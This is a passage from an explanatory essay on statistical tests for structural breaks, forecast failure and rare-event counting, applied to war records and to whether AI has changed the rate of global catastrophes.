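But Perron had chosen the dates knowing the history, and other economists objected that this made a break too easy to find. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* examines the postwar output of seven countries, treating the break date as unknown. The tests could not reject a unit root for five of them, including the United States. Japan's output did seem to return to a shifted trend. Ohanian and Kilian (1998), in *Is There a Trend Break in U.S. GNP?*, questioned the choice of events. Standard economic theory implies that wars and depressions have large but temporary effects, which the usual tests do not allow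 for. These papers show that Perron's result depended on treating the dates as known, though they do not prove that American output has a unit root. The opposite error, mistaking natural persistence for a break, is common in river records.

### The last years of the record

Suppose the average of a 100-year series rises by one standard deviation of its yearly noise. If the rise happens halfway through, the simplified formula gives a typical F of 1 / (1/50 + 1/50) = 25, well above 8.68. If it happens five years before the end, the typical value is 4.75, and one year before the end it is 0.99, so the test is likely to miss a change this late in the series.

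The sup-Wald test does not search for breaks near the ends of a record. A break date near either end leaves so few observations on one side that a single odd year can produce a huge statistic. If analysts searched all the way to the ends, the largest statistic would grow without limit as the record lengthened, even with no break. They therefore usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of dates from the search. In an annual record from 1927 to 2026, the latest date the test considers is then 2011, before the first large language models. A large enough later break might still affect the statistic for 2011, but the test would misdate it. Analysts can exclude fewer dates if they use a higher critical value. Statisticians have also developed tests that search every date, but Casini and Perron say these usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size.

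*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews 2002; journal version 2003) presents a test for a break in the most recent years that works even with a single new year. Suppose there are 85 old years and 15 new ones. The analyst calculates how far the new years depart from the fitted equation, then calculates a matching figure for each of the 71 runs of 15 consecutive years in the old record. The p-value is the share of old runs that depart at least as much as the new years. Chow's original test can also handle a short final period, but it needs independent, normally distributed errors. Andrews's test does not, because it uses the old record to estimate how large a departure chance can produce.

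The test requires the old record to be stationary. If the record contains an earlier break, some of the runs used for comparison come from another regime, and the p-value is unreliable. The record must also be long. If the analyst tests one new year against six old ones and nothing has changed, the new year will still be the most extreme about one time in seven. It takes at least 19 old years to bring that chance down to 5 percent.

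More old data cannot make up for a short new period. Whitby reports that the test's power rises quickly with the number of new observations but only slowly with the number of old ones. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes that such a test is inconsistent, meaning that the chance of missing a real change does not shrink to zero however far back the record goes. Whitby also notes that there is no clear rule for how many recent years to test. An analyst who chooses the number after looking at the data brings back the false positives that come from searching for a break date.

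The test also cannot distinguish a new regime from a bad year. In the town's seventh year, the level break and the storm still look alike. Both give a squared error of 11.8, compared with at most 1.4 for any earlier year, and a p-value of zero.

Hansen applied the test to the last three years of his GDP data, which ended in 2011, not long after the financial crisis. He used two versions of the test at each of eight forecasting horizons. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as would be expected by chance, and he found no evidence of instability. But with 12 new quarters, the test could easily have missed a moderate change.

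### Testing again as data arrive

Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, explained why an analyst who wants early warning of a break cannot simply rerun an ordinary test whenever a new figure comes out. Each run has a small chance of a false alarm, and an analyst who keeps repeating the test will, with probability one, eventually report a break that never happened.

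Chu and colleagues proposed two procedures for detecting a break as new data arrive. Both start with a stretch of data from a period believed to be stable. In one, the analyst keeps re-estimating the equation and checks how far the coefficients have moved from their original values. In the other, the analyst keeps a running total of forecast errors, as in CUSUM. Both procedures use a boundary that widens over time to hold the total chance of ever crossing it by luck at, for example, 5 percent. In their simulations, how soon an alarm came depended on the size of the change.

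Recent methods monitor more than averages. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2025), in *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics*, look for any change in a series' distribution, including its spread and extremes, and try their method on compressor sensors from a metro train. This would help with a record like that of the town with the variance break. *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026) found in simulations that such a general method adds no meaningful delay when only the average shifts. The paper measures delay only in runs where the alarm came after the break, so readers have to consider the delays alongside the share of breaks the method found, which the paper also gives. *Online Change-Point Monitoring for Object-valued Time Series* (2026) develops a procedure that can run indefinitely on observations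 more complex than single numbers, although each update takes more computation as the record grows.

All of these methods need data from the new regime. *TWIN* (2025), which describes another monitoring method, makes explicit that an analyst who wants to detect a change within *h* observations has only *h* observations of the new regime to work with. Collecting enough observations is quick with daily sensor readings but may take decades with annual figures. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* (Groen, Kapetanios and Price, 2009), a Bank of England paper, argues that if several related series break together, examining them jointly may reveal the change sooner or with higher probability. However, an analyst may not know beforehand whether the series will break together.

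### What a rejection means

A rejection means that the parameters differ between dates by more than chance would readily explain, but it does not identify the cause. A standard example is the annual flow of the Nile at Aswan from 1871 to 1970, in which most methods find a drop in 1898 or 1899. *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series* (2017) gives what it calls a simple explanation, that the Aswan dam opened in 1898. But *Change point estimation based on Wilcoxon tests* (2016) reports that the dam was under construction from 1898 to 1902, and calls it only a "popular explanation". *Detection of trend changes in time series using Bayesian inference* (2011) attributes the drop partly to the weather and partly to the start of construction. The three papers agree on the date almost to the year, but the flow data cannot show which explanation is right.

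The evidence about the cause is better for the Colorado River. *First versus full or first versus last* (2026) uses annual flows from 1934 to 2021 at two gauges. The flow became much less variable below Glen Canyon Dam, built between 1956 and 1964, but the upstream gauge at Cameo, Colorado, shows no comparable change. The dam is a convincing explanation because the change appears only downstream and dams are known to even out a river's flow.

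Rejecting the hypothesis of no break also does not mean that the new regime will last. The standard Nile record stops in 1970, the year Egypt completed the Aswan High Dam a few miles upstream of the much smaller Aswan Low Dam. Anyone who had treated the average flow since 1898 as permanent would then have needed a new estimate.

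## Forecast failure as evidence of a break

Besides testing the record itself for a break, anyone who has been making predictions from it can check the forecast errors. If a method that was usually off by 1 percent starts missing by 5 percent, always in the same direction, something has probably changed. But forecasts also go wrong when nothing has changed, and some large breaks barely affect them.

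### Which breaks ruin forecasts

The British econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of why economic forecasts sometimes fail badly. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) defines forecast failure as forecasts that are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's fit to past data or from its earlier forecasts. A forecast can be poor without failing in this sense. Share prices, for example, are hard to predict in any year, so missing them by the usual amount is not evidence of a break.

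In a later survey, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), Clements and Hendry trace forecast errors to seven sources and examine whether each source pushes the errors in one direction or only makes them larger.

| Source of error | Example | Do the errors lean one way? |
|---|---|---|
| The level shifts after the forecaster fits the model | A town's average outage rises from five hours to nine | Yes |
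| Another parameter changes | The series returns to its average more slowly | Often not |
| The model gets past levels wrong | It leaves out a trend or an earlier shift | Yes |
| The model gets the dynamics wrong | It uses one past value where two matter | Often not |
| The latest data are inaccurate | A statistical office later revises them | They can, until the revision |
| The coefficients are imprecise | The record is short | Usually not |
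| Unpredictable shocks | A storm | No |

Forecast failure requires the future to differ from the past. A wrong model alone does not cause it, because a model that leaves out something important also fits the past badly, and as long as nothing changes it will forecast about as badly as it fits. The most damaging difference is a location shift, a break in the average level.

A simple equation shows why. Suppose a series tends to return to an average μ, so that each value is

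*y*ₜ₊₁ = μ + ρ(*y*ₜ − μ) + ε,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any gap that remains after a year, and ε is random noise. If the average moves to μ* and the forecaster keeps using μ, the error each year is (1 − ρ)(μ* − μ) + ε. The first part never goes away. If instead ρ changes to ρ* and the average stays put, the error is (ρ* − ρ)(*y*ₜ − μ) + ε. Since *y*ₜ is above μ about as often as below it, these errors average out to zero.

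Clements and Hendry illustrated the difference with a simulated system of two variables. In one run, they changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 times the typical size of the noise but left the long-run averages unchanged. The chart looks almost the same as one with no break. In another run, they moved only the averages, by three times the typical size of the noise, and the break is obvious. A process can therefore change enormously without making forecasts noticeably worse. Such a change may still matter greatly to a government that relies on the coefficients to predict the effects of a policy.

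In 1984 British banks began to pay interest on checking accounts, which made people want to hold much more money in them. Clements and Hendry estimated an equation for M1, a measure of money that includes these accounts, on data from 1964 to mid-1985. The equation fit well, had a sound basis in theory, and had been stable for almost a decade. But for the next four years it kept predicting a fall in inflation-adjusted M1, which instead grew faster than ever before. Nearly all the outcomes fell outside the ranges that should have contained 95 percent of them.

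The equation treated money in checking accounts as earning no interest, which had been true until 1984. If the forecasters had updated the interest rate variable for the new interest-bearing accounts, the equation might have kept working. So whether a break has occurred depends partly on the model. For example, a model that assumes a constant number of catastrophes per year might stop fitting the record after AI arrives. A model that included the relevant features of AI from the start would need no new parameters, but someone would have to know which features to include.

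### Forecasting after a shift

Forecasters can't avoid the first error after an unforeseen shift, but they can avoid making the same error repeatedly. The usual margins of error don't allow for that first error because they cover only noise and imprecise estimates, though some Bayesian models widen them by assigning a probability to future breaks.

The simplest remedy is to predict that next year will be like this year. Suppose the average rises from 5 to 9, ρ is 0.5, and there is no noise. The series then goes from 5 to 7, 8 and 8.5. The old equation predicts 5, 6 and 6.5, which is too low by 2 each year. The simple rule predicts 5, 7 and 8, and its errors shrink from 2 to 1 to 0.5 because the latest value already contains the effect of the shift, whatever caused it. The systematic error disappeared when Clements and Hendry rewrote the M1 equation to predict from the latest changes, without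 pulling money back to its old relationship with income and interest rates.

This explains why crude rules have long tended to beat elaborate models in economics, and why forecasters who shift their equations up or down after a run of errors, as Lucas noticed they did, tend to do better than those who trust the equation. Adding the last error to the next forecast has much the same effect as predicting from the latest change.

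The drawback of this remedy is that the latest value includes this year's noise, which the forecaster then carries into the next prediction. Clements and Hendry describe a comparison between the Norwegian central bank's model and a rule that growth will stay at its latest rate. Over a single stretch of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and the simple rule worst. When the researchers split the same 12 quarters into three shorter periods and made a new forecast for each, the simple rule did best, because it had more chances to start from a date after a shift.

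The simple rule that each year will be like the last is of little use for forecasting catastrophes. A forecaster who followed it would predict no catastrophe until one happened, and would then predict another for the following year.

One large error, like the town's bad seventh year, can't show whether the average has shifted. Clements and Hendry point out that the next observation can help. If the average has shifted, the next value should also be far from the old average, on the same side. If the extreme value was a rare draw from an unchanged distribution, the next one will probably be ordinary, and another extreme one could fall on either side. Several errors in the same direction are therefore much better evidence of a shift than one error of any size.

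### Comparing new errors with old ones

*Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) presents a formal test of whether a model's forecasts have worsened enough to count as evidence of a break. For each forecast, the analyst takes the squared error (or another measure of loss) and subtracts the model's average loss on the data used to fit it. The difference is called the "surprise loss", and it should average about zero if the process is stable. The analyst divides the average surprise loss by its standard error and declares a breakdown if the result is too large to be explained by chance.

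We can use the six versions of the town's record to illustrate what the test measures. Suppose the mayor predicts that each of years 7 to 12 will match the average of years 1 to 6.

| What happens | Average squared error, years 1–6 | Average squared error, years 7–12 | Average surprise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Break in level | 0.7 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| Break in trend | 0.7 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
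| Break in variance | 0.7 | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| Temporary disturbance | 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Slow drift | 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The break in variance, which the Chow test on the average missed, produces a large surprise loss, so the comparison is useful for anyone worried about extremes. But the mayor can't tell from the surprise loss alone whether outages have become longer or only more erratic. To find out, the mayor has to check whether the errors share a sign, as they do after the break in level, or cancel out, as they do after the break in variance.

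Surprise losses can also be positive when nothing has changed. A model always fits the data used to estimate it a little too well, because its coefficients partly fit the noise. With *k* coefficients and *m* observations, the average squared error is about σ²(1 − *k*/*m*) on the old data and about σ²(1 + *k*/*m*) on new data, where σ² is the variance of the noise. For a plain average of 100 observations, the error is about 2 percent higher on new data. For an equation with 20 coefficients and the same number of observations, it is about 50 percent higher, even without a break. Clements and Hendry think economists blame forecast failures on overfitting too readily. They are probably right about the largest failures, but an analyst still has to allow for overfitting.

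Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to Phillips curve forecasts of American inflation and found a breakdown. They linked it to changes in the volatility of inflation and in how the Federal Reserve responded to the economy. The Lucas critique gives a theoretical reason to expect a break when a central bank changes its rule, so here the theory and the record of bad forecasts both suggest one.

### When old data still help

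Data from before a break are often still useful for forecasting. Suppose a forecaster has *n*₁ observations from before a break and *n*₂ from after it, the mean shifted by δ at the break, and the noise has variance σ² throughout. To predict the next observation, the forecaster can use either the average of the new data or the average of all the data.

The new data give an unbiased forecast, but a noisy one if there are few of them. Its expected squared error is

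σ² + σ²/*n*₂,

where the first term is the noise in the next observation and the second comes from estimating the average. Using all the data makes the estimate steadier but pulls it toward the old average by δ*n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). The expected squared error is then

σ² + σ²/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) + δ²*n*₁²/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)².

The second expression is smaller than the first when

δ² < σ²(*n*₁ + *n*₂)/(*n*₁*n*₂).

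With 100 old observations and 4 new ones, the old data help if the shift is smaller than about 0.51σ, or roughly half a standard deviation of the noise.

| New observations, after 100 old ones | Shift above which it pays to drop the old data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ |
| 4 | 0.51σ |
| 10 | 0.33σ |
| 25 | 0.22σ |
| 100 | 0.14σ |

If σ is 1 and there are four new observations, a forecast from the new data alone has an expected squared error of 1.25, whatever the size of the shift. Using all the data gives an error of 1.09 if the shift is 0.3 and 1.93 if the shift is 1. Even a forecaster who is certain that a small break has occurred should therefore keep using the old record for a while, but doing so after a large break makes the expected error much larger.

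More old data would hardly change this. With an unlimited old record, the threshold for four new observations would be 0.50σ instead of 0.51σ.

The calculation treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally harmful, which is doubtful for catastrophes. A government that underestimates a danger may lose far more than one that overestimates it by the same amount, so it could reasonably drop a reassuring old record earlier than the formula implies. By the same reasoning, it would have grounds to keep an alarming old record longer.

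### How often breaks matter for forecasts

In practice nobody knows δ, and usually nobody knows the break date. The econometricians Tom Boot and Andreas Pick used the trade-off to build a test for whether a break was large enough that a forecaster would do better to use only the data after it. Standard tests check only whether there was any break.

Showing that a break is large enough to justify dropping the old data takes stronger evidence than showing that a break occurred. For a known date and a long record, the 5 percent critical value rises from 3.84 to 7.00. When the date is uncertain, the break must be larger still, because a forecaster who splits the record in the wrong place either discards data from after the break or keeps data from before it. *A near optimal test for structural breaks* (Boot and Pick, 2017) found that the break needed to justify dropping the old data can be up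 to three times as large as when the date is known.

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, tried the test on 130 monthly series from FRED-MD, a database of American economic and financial data. The series run from 1960 to 2015 and cover subjects such as employment, prices, interest rates and share prices. For each month from July 1970 on, they took the previous ten years of data, tested for a break in the level, and forecast the next month. They did this with two equations, one that predicts from the latest month and one from the latest six.

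| | Latest month only | Latest six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year windows with a break, sup-Wald test | 21.9% | 11.4% |
| Ten-year windows with a break that matters for forecasting | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Reduction in mean squared forecast error from using the new test | 5.2% | 7.1% |

So breaks that mattered for forecasting were between a third and half as common as the sup-Wald test suggested. The last row compares dropping old data only when the new test detects a break with dropping it whenever the sup-Wald test does. It counts only windows where at least one of the tests detected a break. The gain from using the new test is modest, but it appeared in all eight groups of series and was largest for interest rates and exchange rates.

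Some series on employment and consumption had a relevant break in up to 70 percent of windows, while prices and share prices had hardly any. After the financial crisis of 2008–09, the new test found as many breaks as the older sup-Wald test. From 2010 the sup-Wald test still found many, but the new test found far fewer. By then the crisis was further back in each window, so a forecaster had plenty of newer data.

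These figures are for forecasts one month ahead, from series with 120 observations in each window. They are good evidence that economists announce more breaks than forecasters need to act on, but they do not show how often a break matters when the forecast covers decades and the record contains a handful of events.

### Forecasters of AI

Human judgment can fail in the same way as an equation. People who forecast AI must judge how far past trends will continue, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to score.

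The largest such exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that there were 169 participants. About half were experts on the relevant dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages, discussing and revising their forecasts. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes by October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

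The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk that summarizes the institute's results. Months of structured argument, with rewards for being persuasive, hardly narrowed this eightfold gap.

The tournament's forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, but it also had short-term questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI progress that actually occurred, and superforecasters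 9.7 percent.

The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best high school students. In July 2025, AI systems solved enough of its problems to earn a gold medal. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

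An event with a true probability of 2.3 percent happens about once in 43 tries, so a single surprise of this size is weak evidence that a forecaster's method is wrong. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, for the same reason as with a location shift. But the AI questions were not independent, because progress in large language models drove most of the results. The misses are therefore closer to one large surprise than to several separate ones.

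The misses also do not show that AI progress sped up. Forecasters who expected a steady trend to flatten would have been wrong in the same way if it had continued unchanged. In Clements and Hendry's terms, the forecasts failed, but this does not establish whether the world changed or the forecasters' view of it was always too cautious. Determining which requires the capability data.

In June 2026 the institute published newer forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes predictions about the longest software task that AI can complete with 80 percent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the institute ran the survey.

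| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Superforecasters, who had been more skeptical than experts about AI progress in 2022, now expected this milestone sooner than experts did. That looks like a good forecaster's correction after repeated errors in one direction. The experts' two answers are harder to reconcile. They expected the task length to grow about 2.3 times in the remaining months of 2026. Growing from 3.4 hours to 8 requires almost the same proportional increase, yet their median date for it was three to four years later. The two medians may reflect different people's answers, and experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. Even so, a straightforward extrapolation would reach eight hours sometime in 2027, and these forecasts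 as a group imply that the trend will soon break toward slower growth, as the 2022 forecasters wrongly expected.

### From capability to catastrophe

Underestimating AI's progress arguably makes someone a worse judge of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Any estimate of AI risk by 2100 depends on how capable AI becomes before then, and a person who thought an olympiad gold medal was decades away probably expected other capabilities to arrive slowly too. Both forecasts may also come from the same habit of mind. Superforecasters succeed on short-term questions largely by assuming that things will go on much as before, which works well until there is a structural break.

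The strength of this argument depends on how a person arrived at a low estimate, which becomes clearer if we split it in two:

chance of extinction = chance of very powerful AI by 2100 × chance of extinction if it arrives.

Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38 percent by giving very powerful AI a 40 percent chance and extinction a 0.95 percent chance if it came. In 2026 the median superforecaster gave an 80 percent chance that AI would outperform top professionals in nearly all mainly non-physical occupations this century. Raising the first number from 40 to 80 percent doubles the total to 0.76 percent, about a quarter of the experts' 3 percent. Even raising it to 100 percent would bring the total to only 0.95 percent. Most of the disagreement in this example is therefore about what happens once powerful AI exists, and an olympiad medal is little evidence about that.

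The tournament offers some direct support for the view that the miss shows little about catastrophe. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Participants also did not simply underestimate technology in general, since they were too optimistic about some other technologies, including the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates of AI risk than the experts, and did as well as them over all 38 questions.

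That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because few of the 38 questions were about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have as little to do with judging AI risk as skill at predicting benchmark scores. The experts did better on the AI questions. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally and updated only on the olympiad result would give the experts' view a weight of 8.6/(8.6 + 2.3), or 79 percent. The weighted average of the two extinction estimates is then 2.4 percent, up from 1.7 percent with equal weights. But this calculation assumes that being right about mathematics is evidence of being right about extinction, which is the point in dispute.

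Clements and Hendry similarly concluded that an economic model can forecast badly because of a shift unrelated to the policy a government is considering, and still be right about the policy's effects. A skeptic might likewise have been wrong about how fast AI would improve and right that people will keep control of it. Whether the mistake weakens the skeptic's view of catastrophe depends on which observations that view rests on, and later studies of what would change skeptics' minds have tried to identify them. A skeptic who was confident because they expected AI to stay weak for decades has lost much of the reason for that confidence. If they instead expected powerful AI and trusted safeguards to work, the relevant evidence is how well the safeguards have worked.

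## Counting rare disasters: how little a short record can show

Counting catastrophes is the most direct way to find out whether they have become more frequent, and it requires no forecasts of AI or theory of how people respond to danger. But catastrophes are so rare that only an enormous change in their rate would show up in a count within a human lifetime.

### Testing an event rate

Suppose a kind of catastrophe has struck once a century on average, and an analyst wants to know whether the rate has risen since some date. If the event rate λ has not changed, the expected number of catastrophes in *t* years is *m* = λ*t*. In the Poisson model, the probability of exactly *k* catastrophes is then e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. The analyst adds up these probabilities for the number observed and every larger number. If the sum is below 5 percent, the analyst concludes that the rate has risen.

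Over 900 years the expected number of disasters is nine. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about 7 percent of the time and 15 or more about 4 percent of the time, so the analyst needs at least 15 to declare a rise. If the rate has doubled, the expected number is 18, and the count reaches 15 about 79 percent of the time. Statisticians usually aim for a power of 80 percent, so detecting a doubling takes about 900 years.

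A shortcut avoids adding up the probabilities. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, unless the expected count is very small. For a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power, the time needed to detect an *r*-fold rise is therefore roughly

*t* = 1.55 / [λ × (√*r* − 1)²].

| Rise from one catastrophe per century | Years needed, square-root shortcut | Years needed, exact sums | Catastrophes needed to declare a rise |
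|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 901 | 906 | 15 |
| Threefold | 289 | 303 | 7 |
| Fivefold | 101 | 110 | 4 |
| Tenfold | 33 | 30 | 2 |
| Hundredfold | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1 |

The time needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the old rate. At Steinhardt's rate of two catastrophes a century, it is half as long as at one a century. At his rate of 0.002 a year for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, detecting a doubling takes about 4,500 years and detecting a tenfold rise about 150. The test works much better on frequent disasters, such as the fatal accidents in British coal mines that statisticians often use as an example.

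These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the old rate exactly and catastrophes occur independently. If one war makes another more likely, counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts, and the analyst needs more events to rule out chance.

### What quiet years show

The chance of no events in *t* years, e^(−λ*t*), falls below 5 percent once λ exceeds about 3/*t*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains its use in drug trials. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. It also warns that seeing no cases does not show that the drug is safe.

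By this rule, it takes 30 years without a catastrophe to rule out a rate of one per decade, and 300 years to rule out one per century. Even if AI made the world perfectly safe tomorrow, an analyst who started from a rate of one catastrophe per century would need 300 years without one to show that the rate had fallen.

The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that when regulators use the rule to classify side effects, some side effects never observed in trials can appear more common than they are. An analyst who made the same mistake with technologies would rate the newest ones as the most dangerous because they have the shortest records.

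If the AI era began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it is four years old, and no event in it has killed 1 percent of humanity. The rule of three then excludes only rates above 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months. The chance of four years without a catastrophe was 96 percent if the rate stayed at one per century, 92 percent if it doubled, 67 percent if it rose tenfold, and 2 percent if it rose a hundredfold. The record so far is therefore strong evidence against a hundredfold rise, weak evidence against a tenfold one, and almost no evidence about a doubling. It is weaker still as evidence against the view that the danger will come from systems more capable than today's, because on that view the relevant period has not begun.

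A single catastrophe in those four years would have been statistically significant evidence of a rise from an old rate of one per century (p = 0.039), but not from Steinhardt's two per century (p = 0.077). A pandemic unrelated to AI would count as much as a disaster that AI caused.

### Has war declined?

Researchers who study war have argued for decades over a similar record. In 1986 the historian John Gaddis called the period since World War II a "long peace", because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided fighting each other directly. The psychologist Steven Pinker cited this peace in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) as part of his case that violence has declined. But he accepted that the sizes of wars follow a power law, a distribution in which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. He therefore considered a war killing 100 million people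 extremely unlikely, but not astronomically so.

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, note that Pinker's main statistical critics don't dispute that battle deaths have fallen since World War II. They disagree with him about whether the process that generates wars has changed or the world has been lucky.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this on the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars between states. He concluded in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) that the likelihood of a large war had not detectably changed in 200 years, and he described the method in a follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The data contain 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset defined "large" wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen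 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated histories in which a war's chance of being large never changes. He kept the 95 starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real ones. A stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars appeared in 62 percent of these histories. If the postwar pattern continued, it would take about another 100 years to stand out from chance. Even if no large war had started after 2003, the pattern would have stood out only a few decades sooner.

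Long lulls are common in such simulations because a few wars account for most of the deaths. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones before meeting a giant. In Clauset's fit to the larger wars, a war ten times as deadly is about 30 percent as frequent. Steinhardt assumed that a catastrophe ten times as deadly is only a tenth as frequent.

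The 62 percent figure is the chance of such a lull at any time in the record. An analyst with a reason to pick the end of the 1930s in advance could use a simpler test. If nothing changed, each of the 24 large wars had a 35 percent chance of falling in the last 64 of the 181 years, and the chance of five or fewer falling there is 10 percent. That makes the long peace look more unusual, though still not statistically significant. In practice, however, people chose the date because the worst war on record had just ended.

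Neither result is good evidence that the rate stayed the same. Even if an analyst knew the old rate of large wars exactly, a test on the 64 later years would have only a 41 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate, and an 88 percent chance of detecting a fall to a quarter. Clauset says that his results rule out only a dramatic change, and that the small number of large wars limits the power of any test.

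Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties, counting civilians as well as soldiers. Over the last 500 years, for which the data are more reliable, large wars appeared to arrive at a constant rate. The later book version, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), concentrates on conflicts that killed more than 50,000 people.

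Cirillo and Taleb also estimated the true average size of a war, allowing for wars larger than any yet seen but no larger than the world's population. Their estimate was at least 1.5 times the average in their data. The average size of past wars is therefore probably below the true average even if nothing has changed, because the record is too short to include enough of the largest wars. They looked only for trends, deliberately avoiding more elaborate analysis of changes over time, so they could have missed a break that later reversed.

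The political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked separately at how often countries start conflicts and how deadly those conflicts become. His book *Only the Dead*, quoted in the Marginal Revolution post *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), reports that the typical rate of starting conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that this fall was "about the only good news". He found no downward trend in the deadliness of wars.

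In an earlier interview, Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller said the world would have to avoid another war on the scale of the two world wars for 70 to 75 more years before anyone could be confident that the rate of such wars had changed. That makes about 150 years in all. He had counted about two such wars per century, and at that rate the rule of three gives the same figure.

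In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) did find a break in the same kind of data that Clauset used. They modeled the sizes of all 95 wars, including the smaller ones, and estimated that the distribution most likely changed in 1950, the year the Korean War began. In *The CAS Year*, slides for a later talk, Hjort (2022) reports no significant change in the size of the median war but a significant one in the upper quartile (p = 0.022), the size that a quarter of wars exceed.

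The date is much less certain than the change. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* gives the team's first estimate as 1965. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and MacKay, 2020) also found a break in 1950, but it reported another in 1910 and possible ones in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s.

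### How the threshold changes the answer

Spagat and colleagues showed how the threshold affects the result by repeating one test at every possible minimum war size. They used Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 that each caused at least 500 battlefield deaths. For each minimum size, they calculated from the arrival rate before 1951 how many wars to expect in the next 61 years, then compared that with the actual number.

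For wars of all sizes, the old rate implies 82 wars after 1950, but there were 49 (p < 0.0001). For wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the median size, it implies about 40, but there were 28 (p ≈ 0.03). For the largest quarter of wars, there was no good evidence of a decline.

Their power analysis shows why. Even for wars above the median size, the test has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in the rate, and the chance drops further as the threshold rises. The non-significant result for the largest wars is therefore about what one would expect whether or not they had become less frequent.

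The result for wars of all sizes is strong. The result for wars above the median size is less secure, because earlier studies had already picked out 1950 using many of the same wars, so the date was not known in advance. Spagat and colleagues do have an independent reason for the date, since historians describe the Korean War as the point at which the superpowers learned to keep their conflicts limited. But the count cannot settle the question for the very largest wars, which are the ones that matter to an analyst worried about global catastrophe.

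Raising the size at which an event counts as a disaster makes each event more relevant and less likely to be missing from the record, but it leaves fewer events to count. A lower threshold adds smaller events, which help only if small and large disasters become more or less frequent together. Analysts make the same trade-off when they count near misses because there are too few accidents.

### Per year, per person or per pair of countries

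The number of wars depends partly on how many countries and people there are to fight them, so researchers often divide by some measure of exposure. Pinker uses war deaths per person, which, as National Geographic explains, lets him compare very different periods and allows for the size of states. The choice of measure makes a large difference. When Spagat and colleagues measured a war's size in soldiers killed per 100,000 of world population, the decline stayed significant for minimum sizes up to 2.7 per 100,000, or about 200,000 deaths today. When they used raw numbers, it was significant at the same level only for minimum sizes up to about 4,000 deaths.

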